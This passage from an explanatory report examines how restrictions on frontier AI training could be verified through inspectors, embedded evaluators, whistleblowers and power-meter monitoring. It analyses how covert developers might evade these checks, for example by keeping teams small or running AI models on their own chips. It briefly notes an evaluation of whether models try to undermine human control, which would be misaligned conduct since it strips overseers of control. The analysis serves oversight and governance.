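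### Inspectors who visit and inspectors who stay

Someone has to install the meters and collect the samples, and inspectors can also question staff and read logs. Surprise visits alone would seldom catch Ostrey training, because it trains for about twelve days a year. A visit on a random day has about a 3 percent chance of falling during the run, and twelve independent random visits have a 33 percent chance that at least one will.

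International inspectors need the host country's consent, which it can give in advance by treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors can enter any site in a member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested such an inspection. Governments may hesitate to make an accusation that could prove wrong, so a right to inspect may go unused.

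The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The United States has fewer than 60 such plants, while there are hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Permanent inspectors at all of these data centres would be expensive, but a regulator could place them at AI developers and rely on meters and occasional visits elsewhere.

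AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The six researchers received company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, though it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals are justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in the largest banks.

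Bank examiners, however, have legal powers that these evaluators lack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

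OpenAI announced its first phase in November, with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly describe the limits on their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the access falls short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but agrees that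 they do not meet Altman's promise.

The evaluators' task also differs from detecting covert training. Apollo's team will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, and Transluce will review the company's own tests. METR will examine one declared training run in detail, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. To check compliance with a legal limit on training, an evaluator would also need the records of every chip the company controls.

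Even so, people inside the company can spot problems earlier than those who test only its products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. A company may also never release a forbidden model, so outsiders might have no product to test.

### Employees who report and researchers who stand out

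An engineer who works on a forbidden training run may know its purpose, while bank records, power meters and satellite images can only help investigators infer it. Whistleblower programmes need no consent from the company, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes them as relatively simple and ready to use. Their main weakness is that nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

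*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. According to the paper, the SEC has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 and also offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. If a court fined Ostrey $50 million under a similar scheme, the engineer who reported it could receive $5 million to $15 million. Someone who exposed a secret government project would face greater danger, and the paper suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

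Legal protection for AI employees has so far mostly covered staff at the largest developers. A California law signed in September 2025 protects certain safety staff at companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An engineer who reported a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at Ostrey would have to rely on general employment law.

Inspectors can also interview staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives them the right to do so at the sites they visit, and an AI agreement could do the same. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that several employees from different parts of a company regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. To hide such research, at least some of the signatories might then have to lie, not just stay silent. But an interviewer can't reliably detect a good liar. The paper notes that scientists have not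 established polygraphs as a reliable way to screen staff, although the CIA requires them.

Governments could also watch the tens of thousands of people who know how to train advanced models. A regulator might notice when several of them leave AI laboratories for a logistics company. But honest companies hire them too, and watching that many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong, would seriously invade their privacy.

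### When a project needs fewer people

Whistleblowers are less useful when fewer people know about a covert project. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports within a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99 percent |
| 20 | 64 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent |
| 2 | 10 percent |

The 5 percent figure is invented, and real decisions aren't independent, since a manager would choose people who seemed loyal. But the table shows why team size matters so much. Ostrey has 20 engineers on its cluster. If AI systems took over most of their work, only two or three people might need to know the secret.

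That could happen before any agreement takes effect, if AI systems do as much research by then as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects. The paper warns that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but adds that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. If Ostrey used another company's AI system to plan and run its training, that company might find the work in its logs. An AI model that Ostrey ran on its own chips would leave no such record with anyone else.

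Data centres still need technicians to replace faulty parts. These technicians are potential witnesses, but they usually have no reason to know what a failed chip was computing.

### Which signals fit which developers

Ostrey is one of the easier cases to check once inspectors can enter its building. It has declared that it runs finished models for retailers, so any sign of a large training run would contradict that declaration. A licensed AI developer is harder to check with the same instruments, because its permitted training draws power in the same pattern as a forbidden run. Inspectors would have to identify each run and measure its size, and power readings are a poor guide to size.

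| Covert developer that financial checks may miss | Best signals of purpose | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich company outside AI, like Ostrey | Power meter, re-run samples, staff | A law that opens its cluster to inspectors |
| Company or individual that rents chips | Cloud provider's usage records | Checks by every provider it might use |
| Cloud, data-centre or mining operator | Inspectors, staff, its customers' records | Declarations of what each customer runs |
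| Licensed AI developer, or someone who pays one | Resident auditors, replayed training steps, staff | Access to records of every chip |
| Established company buying for a barred party | Staff, then checks at the site | Someone finding the chips |
| State project in a national company | Foreign intelligence, including defectors | Sources close to the project |
| Small group below the size limits | Its own members | Someone talking or publishing |

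Cloud operators are hard to monitor because their workload changes with their customers. A monitor that compares the chips' activity with recordings of their declared work would need new recordings whenever the customers' work changed, and a power meter might detect training that a customer is permitted to do. Inspectors would have to combine the meter's readings with customers' statements of how many chip-hours they bought.

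A state project that uses undeclared domestic chips avoids every instrument in this section, since inspectors can't install meters in a building they don't know about. If the state admitted inspectors and they found the site, most of the methods that work on Ostrey could work there.

Checks on chip use are least likely to detect the small group. No inspector has a reason to visit its unregistered chips, and a training run of 10²³ FLOP on rented chips is small enough to escape a customer check aimed at frontier models. A regulator would probably learn about the project only if a member talked about it or published the results.
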